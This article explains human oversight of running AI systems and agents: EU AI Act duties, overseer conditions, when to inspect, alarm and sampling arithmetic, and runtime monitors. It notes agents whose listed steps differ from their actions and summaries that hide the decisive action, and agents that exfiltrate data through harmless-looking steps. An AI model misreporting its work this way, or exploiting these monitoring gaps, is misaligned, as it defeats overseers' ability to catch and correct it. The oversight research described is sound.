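# When and how humans can inspect an automated system while it is running

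## What it means to inspect a running system, and who requires it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, called the overseer, watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. The system may be a self-driving car, a program that trades shares, a tool that ranks job applicants, or an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Lawmakers, engineers and the public often rely on an overseer as a safeguard, and European law will soon require one for many uses of AI. Whether the safeguard works depends on when the overseer looks, what the system shows at that moment, and what the overseer can still do.

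### Before, during and after

People can examine a system before it operates, while it works on real inputs, or afterwards. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at the German conference centre Schloss Dagstuhl, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes these periods as design time, run time and inspection time.

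In software that ranks job applicants, design time is when engineers choose which parts of an application the program reads and whether the recruiter gets a button for overruling it. At run time, the program ranks real people, and a recruiter can look at the ranking before anyone sends a rejection. Inspection time comes later, for instance when a rejected applicant complains and somebody reopens the file. Although people also inspect systems at run time, the term "inspection time" refers only to examination after the fact, also known as post hoc review.

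Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, count a review of a system's past actions as coming after deployment even if the system is still switched on. On that reading, whether the system is still running matters less than whether its output has been acted on. For example, a ranking program may run for years without a break, but a recruiter who reads today's ranking before the letters go out is working at run time, while one who reads last month's ranking is doing post hoc review.

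### Watching and stepping in

The Dagstuhl participants define human oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically at run time, to reduce risks sufficiently. A person may be able to do one without the other, such as seeing errors without being able to correct them, or having a stop button without knowing when to press it. Intervening means changing what the system does or undoing its effect, such as by stopping it, correcting it or overriding its output.

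Lauber-Rönsberg notes that an overseer watching a system may check every output or only a sample, and may do so routinely or only when an affected person asks. A Dagstuhl working group on recruitment software also distinguished between reviewing individual matches of applicants to jobs and monitoring how the algorithm performs overall. The two approaches catch different faults. A recruiter who reads one file at a time may find each decision defensible and still miss a pattern of discrimination that only shows up across thousands of them.

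A human "in the loop" approves each output before it takes effect, so the system stops at a planned point, or checkpoint, and waits until the person responds. A human "on the loop" watches while the system runs and may step in, but the system continues if the person does nothing.

Compulsory approval is sometimes safer than having a person on the loop. But Manheim and Homewood point out that some organisations put a person into an automated process as a formality, without designing the process so that the person's judgement affects the outcome. They call the result a "veneer of human oversight". A person on the loop can be too slow to supervise the system. For example, nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, because it works faster than a person can react.

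Many real arrangements fit neither phrase neatly. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of vehicles but does not watch them continuously. The vehicles request help in critical situations but make time-critical decisions themselves. The overseer mostly chooses routes, contacts a task force or orders a vehicle into a safe state. This saves much human attention, but the overseer may never learn of a fault that the vehicle's software fails to recognise.

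The terms "control" and "oversight" have no settled meanings. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during deployment. They use "oversight" mainly for governance and after-the-fact review, although their category of "active oversight" covers real-time monitoring. The Dagstuhl definition and European law both emphasize run time.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

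Appointing an overseer does not make that person effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of the job, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet.

The first is causal power, meaning the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a factory worker sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague, understands what is about to happen, and hits a broken stop button. The worker lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", as distinct from a real but unattractive option, like halting a whole production line for no reason. The amount of power needed varies. A robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer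 can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the provider, the organisation that built the tool.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. An inexperienced physician who cannot tell that a diagnostic program's diagnosis is wrong lacks epistemic access, even if they are conscientious, alert and free to overrule the program. The condition requires enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge.

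Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Oversight then fails even if the screens are excellent, the stop command works and the overseer cares about the job. This example isolates its condition less clearly than the other two do, because an overseer whose mind has wandered soon stops knowing what the vehicles are doing. Sterz and colleagues accept this overlap and treat self-control as something that the first two conditions often depend on.

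The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist in charge of a university admissions system could have full power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly. A more ordinary problem is that the overseer's role can conflict with reducing the risks. For example, a personnel manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

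Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Organisations therefore cannot create a responsible overseer just by appointing one. If the controls do not work or the overseer cannot understand the screen, the overseer is not morally responsible for the harm, whatever the job description says.

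The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough in a given setting. It lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion and time pressure. Some factors can do both. For example, having to justify decisions can make an overseer more attentive, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may start letting doubtful outputs through.

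### What the EU AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law (Annex I) and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces. The duty is split between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system to use.

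The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces a recital from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

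Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final draft of the Act with their own conditions. The five points already had their present wording in that draft.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
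| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power and self-control |

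The law has almost no counterpart to fitting intentions, since it deals with conduct and not with motives. For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which helps with later inspection more than with oversight while the system is running. Beyond that,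 deployers are free to organise the work as they like. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams in many firms respond to requests for evidence of human oversight by pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough. A chart can establish who has authority, but it isn't evidence of their competence, training or support.

Neither article specifies how quickly an overseer must be able to react, how many systems one person may watch, or what share of errors that person should catch. Sterz and colleagues object that the requirements vary widely in how concrete they are, from a stop button to a proper understanding of the system's limitations. They also note that Article 14 covers the interpretation of outputs but does not mention inputs, which an overseer may need to see just as much.

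A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, which can be hard to define. The Dagstuhl group on driving asked whether a moving vehicle always has such a state, and the recruitment group struggled to define one for software that does not act in real time. Switching off a ranking program halfway through a hiring round does not protect the applicants it has already ranked at the bottom. Lauber-Rönsberg also pointed to gaps in how to oversee highly autonomous agents and in who oversees a system that has no deployer, such as a smart toy in a private home.

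Technical standards should fill in some of this. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply, though courts can still examine whether the oversight is effective. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

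The law's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. So as of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet.

The amending regulation did not change the wording of either article, but it slightly narrowed their scope. The Commission can now limit Article 14 for certain products where sector-specific law gives equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Employers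 must now support such learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The stricter requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 is unchanged.

### A narrower rule for trading software

EU law on algorithmic trading is more concrete. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to monitor trading in real time, generate alerts within a set time and have a means of cancelling all their orders. An inspector can check each of these requirements by timing or testing the system, but there is no comparable test for whether someone "properly" understands a system.

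Much of the difference comes from subject matter. Trading rules deal with one activity, for which withdrawing every open order is an obvious emergency measure, although it cannot reverse a completed trade. The AI Act has to cover medical devices, border checks and recruitment in a single article. The two bodies of law also overlap, since under Article 26 of the Act a financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system by complying with those rules.

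### Can a law create a capable overseer?

A legislature can require an overseer without showing that anyone can do the job. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has made this argument most forcefully. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls for human involvement and discretion, although the evidence suggests that people may be ineffective at supervising AI. People accept faulty outputs from systems they trust, override accurate ones when they trust themselves more, and can start approving an agent's actions out of habit. Training and displays of the system's confidence help in some studies but not in others.

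Organisations often adopt an AI system because it is supposed to outperform human experts, yet they put those same experts in charge of catching its mistakes. Green worries that the overseer's presence legitimises a flawed system. The proposed institutional remedy is to produce evidence that people can carry out human oversight before a law relies on it.

The usual reply is that no one expects the overseer to do everything. The Dagstuhl group that worked on the definition described oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, dependent on other safeguards and possibly shared among several people. Article 14 likewise directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are applied. Sterz and colleagues add that operators do sometimes catch a system's errors, and that better design can help. In one approach, the machine proposes a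 set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it automatically; otherwise a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, restricting the choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

The reply rebuts the claim that oversight is worthless, but it is weaker against Green's demand for evidence, because no later safeguard catches what the last layer misses. If an authority tolerates a riskier system because a person is watching it, someone ought to measure how well that person performs. The Dagstuhl group on evaluation proposed ways to do so, such as comparing how a system performs with and without oversight and recording how long overseers take to resolve a problem. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a provider or a deployer to run such a comparison.

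## Theory of timing: the moments at which an inspection can change the outcome

Some forms of oversight fail on paper, before anyone measures how well the overseer performs, because the overseer cannot act in time. An intervention can prevent lasting harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until nobody can undo the harm.

The three times on the left run one after another, starting when the error occurs. The time on the right also starts then. The time to notice includes any wait until the overseer next looks, and the time to act includes the system's delay in responding, such as a car's braking time. The table applies the condition to three cases, using invented numbers.

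| Error | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Time until the harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program sends faulty orders | 20 s | 40 s | 5 s | 65 s | 0.01 s for the first trade |
| A self-driving car drifts towards a barrier | 1 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 2 s |
| Admissions software misreads foreign grades | 2 days | 1 day | 1 hour | about 3 days | 4 days, when the rejections go out |

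The trading supervisor acts far too late to stop the first faulty trade. If the program sends 100 faulty orders a second, 6,500 will have gone out before the supervisor cancels the rest. But if it would take 20,000 such orders to bankrupt the firm, the supervisor has 200 seconds to prevent that and needs only 65. Whether the supervisor can act in time therefore depends on which harm the inspection is meant to prevent. An automatic halt can also add time, as a five-second pause in futures trading did during the crash of May 2010.

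The driver is half a second too slow. A warning ten seconds ahead would give the same driver more than enough time, which is one reason experimenters measure how long real drivers take to regain control. The admissions officer has almost a day to spare. Even after the rejections go out, the university can reverse some of them if the applicants have not yet accepted places elsewhere.

Oversight can meet the condition and still fail, since the admissions officer might look at the ranking for four days and never notice the fault. The calculation can therefore rule out an arrangement, but showing that one is effective requires measuring how people perform when they use it.

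### Seven moments in one task

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move a database of 200,000 customers to a new server. The agent plans the work, copies the records in 20 batches over three hours, switches the company's website to the new database, emails the customers about the change and deletes the old database. But it wrongly leaves out 30,000 customers who have not ordered anything for two years. An overseer could look for the fault at seven moments.

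Before the agent starts, the overseer can read its plan and change any part of it in a few minutes, because nothing has been done yet. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, notes that editing a plan may be more productive than approving or rejecting it. An early objection also avoids leaving a job half done. Anthropic makes this point in its written principles for its AI model, Claude, with the example of a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do. An overseer who reads "copy the customer records" cannot tell that 30,000 will be missing. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues observed eight people supervising agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it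 did. For example, an activity list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, while a screenshot showed 9 July selected.

The agent can also stop just before it deletes the old database and ask for approval (a permission prompt). The overseer can then compare the two databases, find that the new one has only 170,000 of the 200,000 customers, and copy the rest from the old one. Some harm has already happened, because the missing customers have been unable to log in since the website switched over. The prompt also takes the overseer's attention and makes the agent wait for an unknown length of time. To shorten the wait, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the steps that depend on the paused one. The agent could, for example, go on testing the website. The request has to come before the deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking only after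 an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

An overseer who watches the copying as it happens can see each command and stop the agent after the first faulty batch, but this takes three hours of attention. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched to catch errors or wrong assumptions, though this often felt like wasted time. One of them caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Most found the trace, the running record of the agent's steps, hard to read. Watching is also little help with the deletion itself, which may take less than a second. If the overseer stops the agent mid-batch, someone has to work out which records have arrived.

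The company could instead make the agent pause every 30 minutes. The overseer would see a stable intermediate result and need to review only the steps since the last pause. If the first batches were faulty, the agent would have to redo at most half an hour of copying. But the pauses take time even when nothing is wrong, and they are scheduled without regard to what the agent will do next. If the deletion falls between two pauses, the overseer learns of it too late.

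An alarm takes less attention. A simple program could count the customers in each batch and alert the overseer when some are missing. IMDA recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its task. How much the overseer can still change depends on how soon the alarm sounds. The company also has to anticipate each kind of fault, since a count reveals missing customers but not swapped telephone numbers.

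An overseer can also inspect the finished result before it takes effect. The agent builds the whole new database while the website still uses the old one. The overseer can then compare totals, try out some accounts and discard the new database if it is wrong. This delays the switch and requires paying for two servers and transferring orders that arrive in the meantime. The finished result may also not show how the agent produced it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred.

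Finally, the overseer may look only afterwards, for instance when a returning customer complains that an account has disappeared. By then the real consequences are visible, including some that no earlier inspection could have revealed. But inspection at this point mostly helps the next migration, because the old database is gone and the company can recover the missing customers only if it has a backup. Even then, replacing the new database with the backup would erase every order since the move.

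### Gates, switches and three modes of correction

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what the person's action causes. The process needs approval from a person in the loop, whom they liken to a gate. A person on the loop, whom they liken to a switch, may step in. A well-known scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind. In the database example, if the overseer is at lunch when the agent is ready to delete, the old database survives under an approval rule but not under a ten-minute veto rule.

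Baum and Laux then divide the on-the-loop role into three modes. In the synchronous mode, the person can change a particular output before it takes effect. This includes watching the copying and inspecting the finished database before the website starts using it. They call this second kind of review "synchronous with latency" because hours may pass before the output takes effect.

In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews daily logs or holds weekly audits and changes how the system will behave in future. This can lead to better instructions for the next agent, but it cannot bring back a database that has already been deleted.

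In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system acts, such as withholding permission to delete anything. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver has no time to correct the braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Every design decision limits what a system will later do, so Baum and Laux count limits as anticipatory only if the system is already in service, the limits are meant for a specific setting, and people can revise them based on how the system behaves.

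The taxonomy also shows why people disagree about whether a review happens at run time. The provider's run time lasts from the system's first use until its withdrawal. Within that period, each deployer goes through its own cycle of design, operation and inspection. A weekly audit is therefore post hoc review for the deployer but falls within the provider's run time.

Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain viable when agents act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to react. The timing condition supports this, since a limit set in advance doesn't require anyone to react while the agent is running. However, someone has to foresee the danger. Without permission to delete, the agent could not have destroyed the old database, but it could still have left out 30,000 customers.

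### How often to look

If an overseer checks every T minutes, and errors are equally likely at any moment, the next check comes T/2 minutes after an error on average and T minutes after it at worst. The average can mislead when the overseer has limited time to act. Suppose harm becomes permanent ten minutes after an error and the overseer needs four minutes to understand and act. The next check must then come within six minutes of the error. If the overseer checks every 12 minutes, the average wait is six minutes, but the check comes too late for half of all errors.

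Let W be the time from an error until its harm is permanent, R the time the overseer needs to understand and act, and T the time between checks. The overseer is in time for a share (W − R)/T of errors, or for all of them if T is no longer than W − R. In this example, W − R is six minutes, so an overseer who checks every half hour is in time for only one error in five. Being in time for every error requires a check at least every six minutes. These figures assume that the overseer recognises every error at the next check.

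Frequent checks cost time as well. Engineers have long weighed the cost of inspecting railway tracks and factories against the cost of repairing them, and Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. In their model, the user confirms whether the work so far is right. If it is wrong, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, looks for the first error and corrects it, and then waits while the agent redoes everything from there. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first error falls on step m with probability

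p^(m−1) × (1 − p).

For each point where the next check could happen, the model adds the time needed to confirm the work to the expected time for finding errors and redoing steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time. The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If each step has a 90% chance of success, ten steps all succeed about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, so there is much less reason to interrupt.

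Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule shortened the average task by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. This fits the model, since an early error spoils more of the later work.

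But the model measures only time, so a deleted database counts as no worse than a long delay. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that future work explore compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is.

### Sampling and alarms

An organisation that cannot inspect everything may inspect a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 20 bad actions among many and an overseer inspects 5% of all actions. The chance of missing any one bad action is 0.95, so the chance of finding at least one is

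1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

That may be enough to learn that something is wrong with the agent, but it is a poor way to stop individual bad actions, because the inspector finds only one of the 20 on average. This calculation assumes the inspector recognises every bad action in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40%.

Alarms direct attention better, but most of them will be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of the 5,085 alarms are right. Reviewing them at a minute each would take the overseer about 85 hours. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

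Such an alarm is still far better than random sampling. An overseer who inspected 5,085 actions at random would find about five of the dangerous ones, while the alarm leads the overseer to 90. The difficulty is taking each alarm seriously after dozens of false ones in a row.

### Should inspection come before irreversible steps?

Many authors recommend concentrating human attention just before irreversible actions. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that as agents carry out longer tasks, people cannot approve every action and should instead decide at defined points chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

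The timing condition gives a good argument for inspecting a system just before it takes an irreversible step. As a task proceeds, the overseer can see more of the result. As long as every step so far is reversible, the overseer loses only the time to redo some work by waiting. Just before an irreversible step, the overseer therefore has the most information they can get while still being able to correct everything.

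*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested inspection only before irreversible actions, with AI models in place of human overseers. Five models each watched recordings of an agent handling refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model could let the action proceed or replace it, with one replacement allowed per run. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment and let the agent continue. On 62 runs that were heading for failure, the replacements raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points compared with repeating the agent's original action.

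A human overseer might find this schedule tiring, since a run had 17 such moments on average. The supervising models also intervened in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. These false alarms did little damage in the simulated shop, but most of the runs in the test were failures. If only 1 run in 1,000 were heading for failure, even one false alarm in every 25 successful runs would mean about 40 false alarms for each failing run.

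Canale and Soulis also found that skill at explaining failures does not always carry over to preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol examined complete failed runs and was told that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised live, the increase was only 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference between the two.

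Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a limited cost, hard to recover from, and irreversible. They applied a rule based on these classes to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or roughly one in five. That is much less work than approving every action, but a cruder rule that only separates reading from writing would have required about the same number of approvals (1,895).

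#### Harm from harmless-looking steps

A sequence of actions can do damage even if each one looks acceptable. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum that promotes a monitoring tool, gives the example of an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it, which can amount to theft even though each action may be routine. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a set of tests for agents on long tasks, covers failures that may appear only after several seemingly safe exchanges.

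The rule can allow for this if it considers what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's version treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the cruder rule, and added only nine requests in the harmless runs. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out. Because the runs were recordings, the test shows where the agent would have paused, but not whether a person would have refused the action.

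Remy Wehrung, replying to the forum post, asks why anyone gave the agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. Removing one of those permissions would break the sequence without anyone having to watch. Wehrung also objects that supervising every action would amount to permanent suspicion, and points out that regulators do not review every keystroke of a bank's employees. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that banks score every transaction automatically and have people review the small fraction that looks risky. That reduces the work but brings back the problem of false alarms.

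#### Knowing what is irreversible

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to know in advance which steps are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a classification of 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe than it. One reviewer working this way cannot establish which classification is right, but the disagreement suggests that the answer is often not obvious.

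Whether an action can be reversed also depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and then restored the tab. Chromium and Firefox recovered text typed in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers recovered text typed in an editor with formatting.

Other people's work can make a step harder to undo as time passes. If an agent adds a table to a database, deleting the table normally reverses the change. But if a colleague has since entered a row in the table, deleting it also destroys that row, even though the database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone. Someone also has to check that the command works in the current situation and preserves later work.

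*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works. Even those 27 cover different kinds of rollback. Erasing a false entry from an agent's memory, for example, does not reverse a payment that the agent made because of it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's own context, which an operator can always restore to an earlier state, and the outside world, which the operator can only partly restore.

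Waghmare and Sufi treat every unfamiliar action as irreversible, which leads to more interruptions. IMDA advises blocking an action by default when no supervisor is available to approve it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints that designers set in advance with reviews that the agent requests when it is uncertain. These requests can cover steps that nobody thought to classify, but only if the agent detects when it is uncertain.

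Designers can also make more steps reversible, which gives the overseer more time. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database record before the agent overwrites or deletes it. The company in the example could keep its old database for 30 days, which would give it a month to discover the missing customers. It can also hold emails in an outbox for an hour, but it cannot use a saved copy to undo them once they are sent, so *Parallax* recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

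## Theory of observation: what a run reveals and what it cannot

An overseer who looks at the right moment still has to work out, from what the system has done so far, whether it has broken a rule. For some rules, this is impossible however long the overseer watches. Researchers in runtime verification study which rules these are. They build runtime monitors, programs that read the record of a system's run, called a trace, as it grows and report whether the system has kept or broken a rule. Many of their impossibility proofs show that the trace lacks the necessary information. In those cases, a person who sees only that trace cannot be certain either.

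### From a rule to a verdict

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and wants to be sure the agent never pays an unapproved account.

The engineers first choose which events the monitor will receive. Here they need two kinds, "approve account" and "pay account", each with an account number. They then instrument the payment software, which means adding code that sends the monitor a message whenever one of these events happens. If the agent can also pay by company credit card and nobody has instrumented card payments, those payments never appear in the trace.

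Next they state the rule that no payment to an account may come before somebody has approved that account. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Writing the rule down forces decisions such as whether an approval can be withdrawn, which this version does not allow.

A tool then turns the rule into a monitor. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, describe the standard method, which builds two small machines. One recognises every trace that could still keep the rule, and the other recognises every trace that could still break it. The monitor runs both and gives the verdict "kept" if the trace can now only keep the rule, "broken" if it can only break the rule, and "not yet known" while both outcomes remain possible.

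Finally, the monitor reads the events in order and updates its verdict after each one.

| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves account 17 | Not yet known | A later payment could break the rule |
| The agent pays account 17 | Not yet known | A later payment could break the rule |
| The agent pays account 23 | Broken | Nobody has approved account 23 |
| A manager approves account 23 | Broken | A late approval does not undo the breach |

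As the last row shows, a verdict of "broken" is final. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) require every verdict of "kept" or "broken" to rest on a finite trace and never to change. They also require a monitor to be sound, which means its verdicts never contradict the rule. A program that always outputs "not yet known" is sound but useless, so they ask how many of the breaches, or of the successes, a monitor detects.

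### Which rules can a monitor settle?

A rule is monitorable if a finite trace can be enough to determine whether the run satisfies or violates it, however the run continues. The table applies this definition to four rules for an agent that runs indefinitely.

| Rule | Can a trace show a breach? | Can a trace confirm the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unapproved account | Yes | No |
| Eventually file the annual accounts | No | Yes |
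| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Answer every request within ten seconds | Yes | No |

If the agent may pay only approved accounts, one payment to an unapproved account breaks the rule permanently. After a million correct payments, the monitor's verdict is still "not yet known", because the next payment could break the rule. If the agent must eventually file its financial accounts, the monitor can confirm that it has complied once it files them, but can never report a breach, because the agent might still file them later.

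The rule that every request must eventually be answered combines both difficulties. If a supplier has waited a week for an answer, the agent has not yet broken the rule, because it could still answer. If the agent has answered every request so far, it has not yet satisfied the rule, because it could ignore the next one forever. The same argument works for every finite trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) conclude in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that no monitor will ever be useful for this rule. A human overseer is in a slightly better position, because a person can step in after a week's silence without proof of a breach.

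A deadline removes one of the two difficulties. If an agent must answer a request within ten seconds and doesn't, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) adds a deadline in the same way, requiring a robot to set off for the charging station within a specific delay after its battery runs low. However, a rule with a deadline is stricter than one without. An answer after eleven seconds breaks it even if nobody minds waiting, so someone has to choose the deadline with care.

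The monitor also needs a clock. A missing answer produces no event, so a program that runs only when a message arrives might not notice that a deadline has passed. In *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) make the verdict depend on both the trace and the current time. Suppose a request arrives at noon, must be answered within ten seconds, and nothing else happens. The verdict is "not yet known" at five seconds past noon and "broken" at eleven seconds past, although the trace has not changed. They also cover clocks of limited precision. If the clocks can be wrong by half a second, an answer logged 10.2 seconds after the request may have been on time.

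*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for rules in a widely used timed logic. Roughly, the test counts how many times "not" applies to each open-ended "at some point" in a rule. A monitor can detect every breach if all the counts are odd, and every success if all are even. The rule about requests can be written as "it is *not* the case that at some point a request arrives that the agent does *not* answer at some point afterwards". One "not" applies to the first "at some point" and two apply to the second, so the rule meets neither condition. With the ten-second limit, the second "at some point" is no longer open-ended, so only the odd count remains and a monitor can detect every breach.

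Even a monitorable rule may take a long time to produce a verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) therefore defines a stricter form of monitorability, which limits how many events may pass before the verdict. An algorithm can determine in advance whether a rule meets this standard for some classes of timed rules, but no such algorithm exists for a broader class.

#### Runs that end, and monitors that give up

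These results assume that the run never ends. Grosen and colleagues point out that once a system has stopped, its whole trace is available, so an inspector can establish that a request never received an answer. Nobody could have established this during the run. Post hoc review therefore helps with an agent that performs one task and stops, but much less with a service that runs for years.

Some rules can be monitored only part of the time. Suppose a robot must either start in survey mode and eventually deliver a map, or start in patrol mode and keep returning to base forever. Delivering the map shows that a surveying robot has followed the rule, but no finite trace can show whether a patrolling robot has. An ordinary monitor would report "not yet known" both while waiting for the map and throughout a patrol. Ferrando and Cardoso's monitors detect when a verdict has become impossible and stop,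 which frees memory and computing power on a robot that may have little of either. An overseer would then also know to stop waiting for an alarm.

Researchers disagree about whether a rule like this counts as monitorable. Some definitions require only that at least one trace can show whether the rule was followed or broken, while others require that a verdict stay possible whatever has happened so far. Aceto and colleagues therefore treat monitorability as a spectrum, where more rules qualify when a monitor has to guarantee less.

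### Rules that compare several runs

Many rules that matter to the public concern more than one run. If a program gives an applicant 52 points out of 100, an inspector cannot tell from that score alone whether the program treats similar people alike. The inspector has to compare it with another applicant's score. Computer scientists call a rule that relates several runs a hyperproperty.

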